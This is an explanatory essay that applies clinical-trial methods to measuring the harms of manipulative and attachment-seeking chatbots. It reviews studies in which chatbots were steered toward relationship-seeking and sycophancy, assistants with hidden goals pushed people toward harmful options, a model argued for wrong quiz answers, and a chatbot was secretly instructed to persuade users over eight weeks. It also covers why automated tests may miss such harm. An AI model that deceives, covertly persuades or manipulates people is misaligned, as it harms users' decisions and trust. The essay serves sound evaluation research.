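The most precise dose so far has been the chatbot's friendliness in a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Written instructions such as "be very warm" would have been less precise, because a user can talk a chatbot out of its instructions and nobody knows whether "very warm" is twice as warm as "warm".

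Steering vectors largely avoid both problems. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The team assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly, relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then trained another list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding the vector to the activity in one layer makes the friendly reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant reply more likely:

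new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ is the dose. The researchers used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as its developer released it.

The team tested the dose on 297 people before the main trial. Ratings of how warm, personal and human-like the model seemed rose steadily with the steering strength, λ, and its replies remained coherent. Stronger settings damaged the model's other abilities, so the team left them out. The team also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. These requests shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points. The team ran this check at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, so the milder doses in the trial may have been somewhat easier to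 override.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 400 people used each strength. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional or political subjects, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once.

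Over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended than people who used the distant versions. They were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, an effect that a single conversation did not produce. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one additional person came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. This rose to one in 11 when the relationship-seeking versions also discussed emotional subjects. The chatbot's memory made little difference to attachment, though participants clearly noticed it.

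Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that remembers to ask about a job interview is pleasant, but one that claims to have had an interview itself, or gushes about how much it has missed the user, goes beyond what people expect from a machine. The calibration study makes incoherent replies an unlikely explanation for the drop, but it doesn't prove that the uncanny valley is the right one, because the vector changed more than friendliness. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of strengths, so flattery may have put people off.

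Ordinary products are already close to the peak. The team scored 100 models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 matched a strength of about 0.28. Newer models tended to be friendlier than older ones.

### An escalation that goes wrong

A peak in the middle causes problems for any method that assumes a steady rise. For example, a developer might test a companion chatbot at low, middle and high friendliness, with twenty volunteers using each setting for four weeks, starting with the low one. A shorter trial might miss sadness at parting, which rose mainly in the final week of Kirk's trial. An adverse event is a volunteer cancelling plans with another person to keep chatting. The developer will accept a risk of up to 20%, so the trial stops if five or more of the twenty volunteers at a setting do this.

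The table compares two scenarios. In one, risk rises with friendliness. In the other, the high-friendliness setting puts people off, so they don't cancel anything for it.

| Setting | True risk if it rises steadily | Chance of passing | True risk if it peaks in the middle | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 99.7% | 5% | 99.7% |
| Middle | 30% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| High | 50% | 0.6% | 10% | 96% |

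Whether the risk keeps rising or peaks at the middle setting, that setting is too risky and the trial will probably stop there. If the risk peaks there, the developer will wrongly assume that the high setting is even worse. This mistake is fairly harmless, since it only keeps a safer product off the market.

But the middle setting has a 24% chance of passing by luck. Suppose one of twenty volunteers cancels plans at the low setting and four of twenty do at the middle setting. The trial then moves on to the high setting. If the risk does rise with the setting, about ten people there will cancel plans, the trial will stop, and the developer will have good reason to recheck the middle setting. Continual reassessment rechecks it automatically. With initial guesses of 10%, 20% and 35% for the risks at the three settings, it now estimates the middle setting's risk at 22%, which is over the limit.

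If the risk peaks at the middle setting, only about two people will cancel plans to keep chatting at the high setting. Under the same formula, this low number counts as evidence that all milder settings are safe, and the estimate for the middle setting falls to 11%. The developer releases the chatbot with a friendliness slider that users can set anywhere up to high. Many choose the middle setting, where three in ten will cancel plans.

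Testers can make the same mistake when they strengthen a trait such as friendliness to see the worst a model can do. An extremely friendly version could pass while the ordinary product, which is half as friendly, fails.

Medical statisticians have a partial remedy for cases where the response rises and then falls as the dose increases. *Comparison of hierarchical EMAX and NDLM models in dose-response* (Huang and Gajewski, 2020) uses a hypothetical trial of oxygen treatment for brain injury in which 35% of patients did well at the lowest dose, 78% at a middle dose and 9% at the highest. The standard Emax curve can't follow that pattern. Huang and Gajewski added a separate correction for each dose, which stays near zero when the standard curve fits and grows when it doesn't, and the new curve followed the peak. This works only if the trial includes a dose near the peak, so a developer should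 test several strengths close to the one it plans to sell.

In the safer design, which the FDA recommends and Kirk and colleagues used, researchers test every strength at once, randomly assign each person to one, and judge each strength on its own results. With 400 people per setting instead of 20, a setting that harms 30% would have almost no chance of appearing to harm fewer than 20%. The drawback is that hundreds of people use the strongest version before anyone knows what it does. A developer could first run a small escalation to look for immediate distress, with an independent board watching the results, before beginning the large trial. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and people pressed it only for technical problems.

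## Surrogate endpoints: whether early measures predict harm

A developer that has chosen a dose must also choose what to measure. The harm that matters may be a pension lost over several years, and a company that releases a new model every few months won't wait that long. It will use an early measure instead, such as how often the model uses manipulative phrases or how far a person's opinion moves in ten minutes. Drug companies use early measures for the same reason, and some of those measures have predicted the wrong outcome.

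### Why doctors use surrogates, and how one failed

Surrogate endpoints make trials smaller and faster. Suppose 2% of patients with high blood pressure have a stroke each year, and a tablet lowers this to 1.5%. Researchers would need to follow about 21,600 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 280 people for twelve weeks to detect a 5-point drop in blood pressure.

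A surrogate can predict an outcome without causing it. People with yellow fingers get more lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning their fingers would not lower their risk. Even a surrogate that does cause the outcome can mislead if a drug also affects the patient in some other way, as torcetrapib probably did.

The best-known failure came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and widely prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The CAST researchers recruited survivors whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. In 1989, after an average of ten months per patient, the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients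 taking them were dying.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

For every 21 people who took one of the drugs instead of a placebo, about one additional person died. The extra beats were a real warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger a different, fatal rhythm, and counting extra beats did not reveal that risk.

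### Two ways to check a surrogate

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out four conditions that a surrogate should meet:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- For people with the same surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had does not improve the prediction.

The last condition is the demanding one. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, it says:

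P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The drugs in CAST break this rule, since patients who took them had fewer extra heartbeats but were more likely to die. A chatbot could break it too. Among savers who end up rating a risky fund at 70 out of 100, 30% of those who read printed cards might move their money into it, compared with 45% of those who talked to a chatbot. The chatbot would then have affected behaviour in a way the rating did not capture.

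A single trial can rarely establish the last condition. Researchers have to show that a difference is absent, which takes a very large sample. They also have to compare people who reached the same rating in different ways, and randomisation doesn't make those people alike.

Statisticians therefore prefer to look across many trials. For each trial, they estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the true outcome, then fit a line through the results:

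effect on true outcome in trial *i* = α + β × (effect on surrogate in trial *i*) + error*ᵢ*

If the points lie close to the line, the surrogate is useful because a treatment's effect on it in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome. Closeness is usually measured by R², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect and 0 when the surrogate has no predictive value. Researchers did this analysis for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, using 18 trials with 20,898 patients. Treatments that kept more patients free of cancer for three years also kept more alive at five years, and the relationship was close enough for later trials to use the three-year measure.

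A developer choosing between two chatbots needs to know whether the one that shifts opinions more also causes more action. Whether the surrogate, opinion change, predicts which individuals will act is a different question. In a trial of one chatbot, the people whose opinions shifted most may also be the most likely to act, perhaps because they are easily enthused.

For an investment chatbot like the one Ruth used, the possible measures form a chain:

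automated score → manipulative replies to real customers → changed beliefs → changed behaviour → lasting harm

The measures on the left are quick and inexpensive, but a developer can rely on them only to the extent that they predict what is to their right.

### From automated scores to manipulative replies

Automated tests that predict how dangerous a model is should at least agree on which models are worst. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The average correlation among the eight tests that gave repeatable results was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

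Random error explains little of the disagreement, since the two halves of each of these eight tests correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. Correcting for the remaining error would raise the average agreement only to 0.29.

That limits how good the tests can be as a group. Imagine a true ranking of the fifteen models, from most to least harmful. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with each other, then:

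highest possible average correlation with the true ranking = √[(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*] = √[(1 + 7 × 0.25) ÷ 8] ≈ 0.59

One of the eight measures might still match the true ranking perfectly, but the comparison can't show which one. Each measure might also predict a different harm. MakeMePay, for example, could predict fraud.

Refusals account for part of the disagreement. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the rise came from a few cases where a model refused nearly the whole test. Indirect refusals also contributed to the disagreement, as when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected false claims instead of defending them. Under ordinary scoring, the false-claim test had an average correlation of −0.26 with the other tests. When the researchers counted only attempts that argued for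 the claim, that correlation rose to 0.38.

How well the tests correlate also seems to depend on the kind of task. The five tests of honest persuasion correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.56 on average, while the three tests of manipulation hardly correlated at all, at 0.03. With only eight tests this pattern is tentative, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to screen for manipulation. Another problem is that the tests correlated somewhat across the ten smaller models but not at all across the five most advanced, which are the ones regulators worry about.

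Some of the agreement may have little to do with persuasion. One test, in which models try to win support for an opinion, ranked them much as general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following did, with a correlation of 0.90, so a developer could get a similar ranking without testing persuasion.

Automated tests do better at comparing different instructions for one model. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue about public policy with simulated users and with real people. They used another language model to judge how many of Gemini's replies contained at least one of their eight manipulative cues.

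| Instructions to the chatbot | Replies with a cue, simulated users | Replies with a cue, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Promote one side, using manipulative cues | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Promote one side | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | Not tested |

The simulation put the first two sets of instructions in the right order, but the rates were more than twice as high as with real people. Simulated users may have argued differently, and the team could push the chatbot harder when nobody would read the result. A limit of, say, 10% in simulated conversations would therefore be much stricter than the same limit in conversations with real people.

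The judge introduces further error. It classified 95% of clear examples correctly but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set. In a small sample, experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed even less with the ordinary raters. People evidently find it hard to say where a strong argument about crime, for example, becomes an appeal to fear.

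### From manipulative replies to changed beliefs

The same experiments with real people are the best evidence on whether manipulative replies work. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics and three countries. They had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

Each person began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the opinion was about a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other safer.

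About a third of the people then turned over cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to the chatbot, which also favoured one side, with or without the instruction to use manipulative cues. Everyone then gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as "switched" if it crossed the midpoint towards the favoured side, and as "firmer" if the person started out neutral or already leaning that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

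The researchers then tested whether people would act, in two ways per study. In the policy studies, people were asked to sign a petition and to donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and could invest a £1 bonus, which might double or halve. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards.

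| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, told to promote | Chatbot, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Belief firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Belief firmer | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
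| Health | Belief switched | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| | Belief firmer | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two chatbots.

On policy topics, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but none of the four outcomes clearly changed. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in petition signing to a rise of 5, so the study could have missed a small effect. Even so, a developer that used the cue rate as a surrogate would have expected the manipulative version to be far more dangerous.

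On finance and health, the same instruction clearly affected three of the four measures of belief. The team didn't count cues in those conversations, because it had validated the judge only on policy, so nobody knows whether the cues were responsible. The chatbot without the instruction was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, so the two versions differed in more than their tactics. In the health studies, people found that chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and it was worse than the cards at making beliefs firmer. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its script.

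The cues did not all predict belief change in the same direction. People were more likely to change their beliefs when their chatbot criticised an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't prove that frightening people backfires, since a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Still, a score that adds up all eight cues could rate a chatbot that puts people off the same as one that persuades them.

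*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested tactics more directly. It gave 233 people imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a tracker with a low upfront price and an expensive subscription. One group talked to an assistant that tried to help. The second group's assistant had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and the third group's had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

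In the financial decisions, about 60% of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% with the hidden goal alone, 42% with the hidden goal plus a list of tactics, and 13% with the helpful assistant. The list made no visible difference, but with only about 39 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate one. The assistant without the list was also free to invent similar tactics. Still, the assistant's goal was a much better predictor of harm in this study than whether it had a list of tactics.

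A measure can also predict persuasion within a study but rank models in the wrong order. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a human or AI persuader chatted with them. People followed the persuader more often when it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more of these words than human persuaders did, which may explain about a fifth of its lead over them. DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

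### From beliefs to actions

Most persuasion studies measure only beliefs, on the reasonable assumption that someone persuaded that a fund is good is more likely to buy it. The results from Gemini partly support this. The chatbot had its largest effects on belief in the finance studies, where it also led more people to invest their bonus. It had its weakest effects on belief in the health studies, where it changed neither of the behaviours measured.

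The effects on beliefs and actions differ in size, though. The finance chatbots raised the share of people with firmer beliefs by 25 to 32 percentage points over the cards, but raised requests for an adviser by only 2 or 3 points, which could be chance. On health, the chatbot told to manipulate switched more beliefs than the cards did but sold hardly any more supplements. On policy and health, people in India were less likely than people in Britain or the United States to end up with firmer beliefs, but more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice. A limit on belief change that protected Americans might fail to protect Indians, although the country figures include people who only read the cards, so they reflect differences between participants more than the chatbot's effect.

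Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a leading AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model tried to get the person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear war or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. The remaining participants discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a petition website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

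The researchers then used a small-scale version of the method medical statisticians use across trials. The first experiment had 15 versions of the persuader, made from five models and three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, so R² was close to zero. In the second experiment, which had eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

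Belief and action could still be related despite those figures. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight versions the range is wider. Each version in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so chance could easily have moved its signing rate by two percentage points. Random error like this pushes the measured correlation towards zero.

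The comparison between instructions is more convincing. One instruction told the model to give facts and evidence, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 to be the best approach for changing political opinions. In the first petition experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random mixture of other instructions. If support drove signing in proportion, the instruction should have produced nearly three times as many extra signatures as the mixture. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points, and the mixture raised it by about 13.

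In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the best at increasing support but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The instruction that raised signing most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the strategies, which included helping people plan when and how to act and leading them through a series of small commitments. Some strategies raised signing by more than 16 points with no clear effect on support, so a developer that tested only opinions would have called them harmless.

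This may be because the two measures pick up changes in different people. Support rose mainly among people who had not backed the petition before, while signing rose mainly among those who already agreed with it and only needed prompting. A trial that recruits undecided people and measures their opinions will miss people who already agree and whom a chatbot persuades to act. Ruth, for example, might already think that the risky fund is the better investment. The danger would then be that a chatbot gets her to move the money tonight without changing her opinion of the fund.

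Petitions may exaggerate the gap between belief and behavior, because signing takes a supporter almost no effort and the AI asked for the signature outright. People probably need more convincing before they move their savings, so belief could be a better predictor of that decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions.

An effect on one action also doesn't reliably predict an effect on another. In the first experiment, the researchers also let people raise money for the petition's sponsor by clicking a button up to 100 times. The AI increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

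### From actions to lasting harm

A signature isn't a harm, and many people would call it good citizenship. The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm, because each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer cost the participant money. We can therefore tell that the participant is worse off without deciding whose politics are right.

In the main experiment, 888 people took the quiz alone or with a persuader, either Claude or another person. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

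| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

The deceptive Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as a deceptive human did. The quiz takers knew their partner might be unhelpful, so they were probably more alert than most people who consult a chatbot.

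Even within a single quiz, early results were a poor guide to later ones. At the start, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. At that rate, only about 4 points would have remained by the tenth question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People seem to have learned not to trust it. They followed its advice 60.5% of the time after they had confidently kept a correct answer that Claude argued against, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

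The same protection may not exist elsewhere. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can immediately catch a chatbot lying about it, but Ruth might not discover for three years that her fund was a bad choice. People are also poor judges of whether an assistant is on their side. In the financial decisions studied by Sabour and colleagues, 97.5% of people with the honest assistant found it helpful, but so did 87% of those with the hidden-goal assistant and 79% of those whose hidden-goal assistant also had a list of tactics. All three figures are high enough to reassure a company that treats customer satisfaction as a sign of safety.

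No study appears to have tracked whether people suffered lasting losses after a manipulative conversation. The choices in these experiments were hypothetical or involved a few pounds, and the researchers measured them within minutes. CAST, a trial of heart drugs, would have looked like a success if it had ended within hours, because the drugs suppressed arrhythmias and the excess deaths became clear only later.

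### A study that would validate a surrogate

None of the early measures would qualify as a surrogate endpoint in medicine. A developer can use automated tests to check whether new instructions make one model more manipulative, but not to rank different models. A count of manipulative cues is evidence of process harm but a poor predictor of what people will believe. Changes in belief are at best a rough guide to what people will do, and may be useless for choosing the safest of several strategies. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures, including the small actions, predicts lasting harm.

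To find out whether an early measure predicts harm, researchers would need many versions of a chatbot as well as many people. If a measure had a correlation of 0.9 with harm across eight versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.98. With 30 versions, the range would narrow to 0.80–0.95.

Researchers could make 30 chatbots by giving each of ten models three sets of instructions: to help the user, to promote a product, and to promote it by any means. They would first run every chatbot through the automated tests. Then they would recruit 31,000 adults, assign 1,000 to each chatbot and 1,000 to a neutral chat, and give each person an account containing £50 of the researchers' money. People could divide the money between two savings products, and most of the chatbots would promote the one with high fees.

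The researchers would record four things in order: the manipulative cues in each conversation, the person's opinion of the two products straight afterwards, how they first divided the money, and how much was left after six months. People could move the money at any time during those six months, so somebody who saw through the advice the next day would lose little. The loss at six months is the true outcome, and the three earlier measures are candidate surrogates. If losses had a standard deviation of £10, the researchers would know each version's average loss to within about 60 pence. The accounts alone would cost £1.55 million.

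For each candidate, the researchers would plot its 30 effects against the 30 effects on money lost. They should fit the line using the 21 versions made from the seven older models and see how well it predicts the nine made from the three newest, because a developer will always be using the surrogate on a model that didn't exist when researchers validated it. A developer that wants to show a model is safe should also use the upper end of the prediction:

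highest plausible loss = α + β × (effect on surrogate) + margin of error

A poor surrogate has a wide margin of error, so it would rarely be enough to clear a model.

Validating a measure for savings would not validate it for health advice or companionship, where a chatbot may cause harm in other ways. The researchers would also have to repeat part of the study as models changed, because a measure that worked for older models might fail for newer ones. In trials of statins, an older class of drugs, lowering "bad" cholesterol had predicted fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib also lowered it, but more patients taking the drug died.

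## Whether effects found in trials appear in ordinary use

The savings study sketched above would follow real money for six months, but it would still be partly artificial because the researchers would ensure that nearly everyone talked to a chatbot about savings. Once a company releases a chatbot, customers decide what to ask, how long to listen and whether to come back. An effect found in a trial may therefore be smaller in ordinary use, or larger among people the trial didn't recruit.

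### Efficacy and effectiveness

Doctors have the same problem with the contraceptive pill. *Contraceptive failure in the United States* (Trussell, 2011) estimates that 0.3% of women who take the pill exactly as directed become pregnant in their first year of use. Among typical users the figure is 9%, because people forget pills or let their supply run out. The 0.3% reflects the pill's *efficacy*, how well it works under ideal conditions, and the 9% reflects its *effectiveness*, how well it works in practice.

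*The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* (Heather, 2014) takes its definitions from the health researcher Brian Flay. An efficacy trial ensures that people receive the treatment and comply with it. A treatment that works in such a trial can still fail in ordinary practice because it doesn't reach the right people or they don't accept it.

Reviews of earlier trials found that a short talk with a doctor or nurse helped heavy drinkers cut down, but three large trials in ordinary general practices then found no benefit. In the English trial, some patients got only a leaflet, while others also got five minutes of advice or twenty minutes of counselling, and all the groups did about equally well. The advice may not work, or busy staff may not have delivered it properly. Heather suspects poor delivery, and concludes that nobody can interpret a null result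 from ordinary practice without an efficacy trial to compare it with and a check on what people actually received.

Medical treatments usually do worse in practice than in trials, but *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* points out that they can also do better, because doctors and patients choose who gets them. A chatbot's effects could likewise be larger in ordinary use than in a trial. The people who choose to spend every evening with a companion app may be the ones who get attached most easily. A trial that assigns the app at random would average them with people who would never have downloaded it, and so could understate the effect on actual users.

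If a chatbot manipulates people less in ordinary use than in trials, the difference protects users, whereas a drug that works less well outside trials helps patients less. A developer could reasonably cite this difference as a reason to release a model that manipulated people in the laboratory, but would have to show that the difference exists and will last.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

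Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into two similar steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Most studies of AI measure only acceptance. The team combined the two steps into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ chance that one exposure persuades

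Two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans first tested acceptance, meaning how much a message persuades the people who receive it. A chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. In the first experiment, each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

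They then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Offering people $1 for a conversation lowered the price of each one. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

The third column of the table gives their estimates, from which Simon takes the range of $48 to $75. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the same range for the journal version. The last column is a recalculation.

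| How the voter meets the message | Cost of one exposure | Cost per persuaded voter | Cost if 14% of every survey effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The estimates depend on how much of the effect measured in a survey persists outside it. The team asked 12 experts to estimate this share for YouTube advertisements, and the median answer was 14% and the lowest 1%. They used the 1% because field experiments usually find that campaigning has very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But they assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous. If advertisements keep 14%, they cost $7 per persuaded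 voter, which is roughly seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots, even if chatbots keep their full effect. The claim that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends almost entirely on applying a large discount to advertisements and none to chatbots.

There is stronger evidence that it is hard to get people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot two messages.

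Better models can make people more likely to accept a chatbot's arguments, but not more likely to start a conversation with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the tuition experiment in August 2025 with newer models, which raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot would fall by a third.

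### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company whose chatbot already has millions of users could secretly instruct it to favour one side whenever a subject came up, without paying to reach anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2026. It is probably the closest study so far to an effectiveness trial of AI persuasion.

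The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to it, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

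The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It argued against whatever position the person already held.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

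The covert chatbot could bring up basic income only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. The researchers chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about money and work. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so even this trial went somewhat beyond ordinary use.

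The table compares the covert chatbot with the other two groups combined, as measured before the open conversation. It also compares the open conversation with a chat about autumn. The ratings in the last two rows compare the covert chatbot with the ordinary one, and the open conversation with the autumn chat. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
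|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in SDs | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me", in SDs | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Biased", in SDs | 0.12 | 1.28 |

One open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert hints. The effect of the hints is only just distinguishable from zero, and it is statistically significant only because the team had registered a one-sided test for change in the direction the chatbot argued. The weekly surveys didn't show it growing. The team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

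The open conversation makes the small covert effect much easier to interpret because it showed that these voters could be persuaded about basic income. It served as an efficacy trial in the same population, of the kind Heather found missing.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. In September they added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and, a week later, a set of suggested questions about money and the economy. All three groups got both features, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had heard about basic income at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Without the changes, the effect would probably have been smaller still.

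The covert group was also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't trust it measurably less or send it clearly fewer messages. A company might accept these effects, but a more forceful instruction would probably provoke a stronger reaction. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public noticed at once.

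### The effect on the people it reached

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never gave the covert chatbot an opening. To estimate the effect on those it reached, the team used the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Assignment to the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points among those who took the final survey. (The 60% is higher because it also counts mentions that didn't clearly take the assigned side.) If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, then:

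0.034 = 0.51 × (effect on those reached) + 0.49 × 0

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The team's own figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

Comparing people who heard about basic income with people who didn't would undo the randomisation, since someone who asks a chatbot about unemployment may have changed her views because she lost her job. Dividing the effect of random assignment by the difference in exposure between the assigned groups avoids this problem, but only under certain assumptions.

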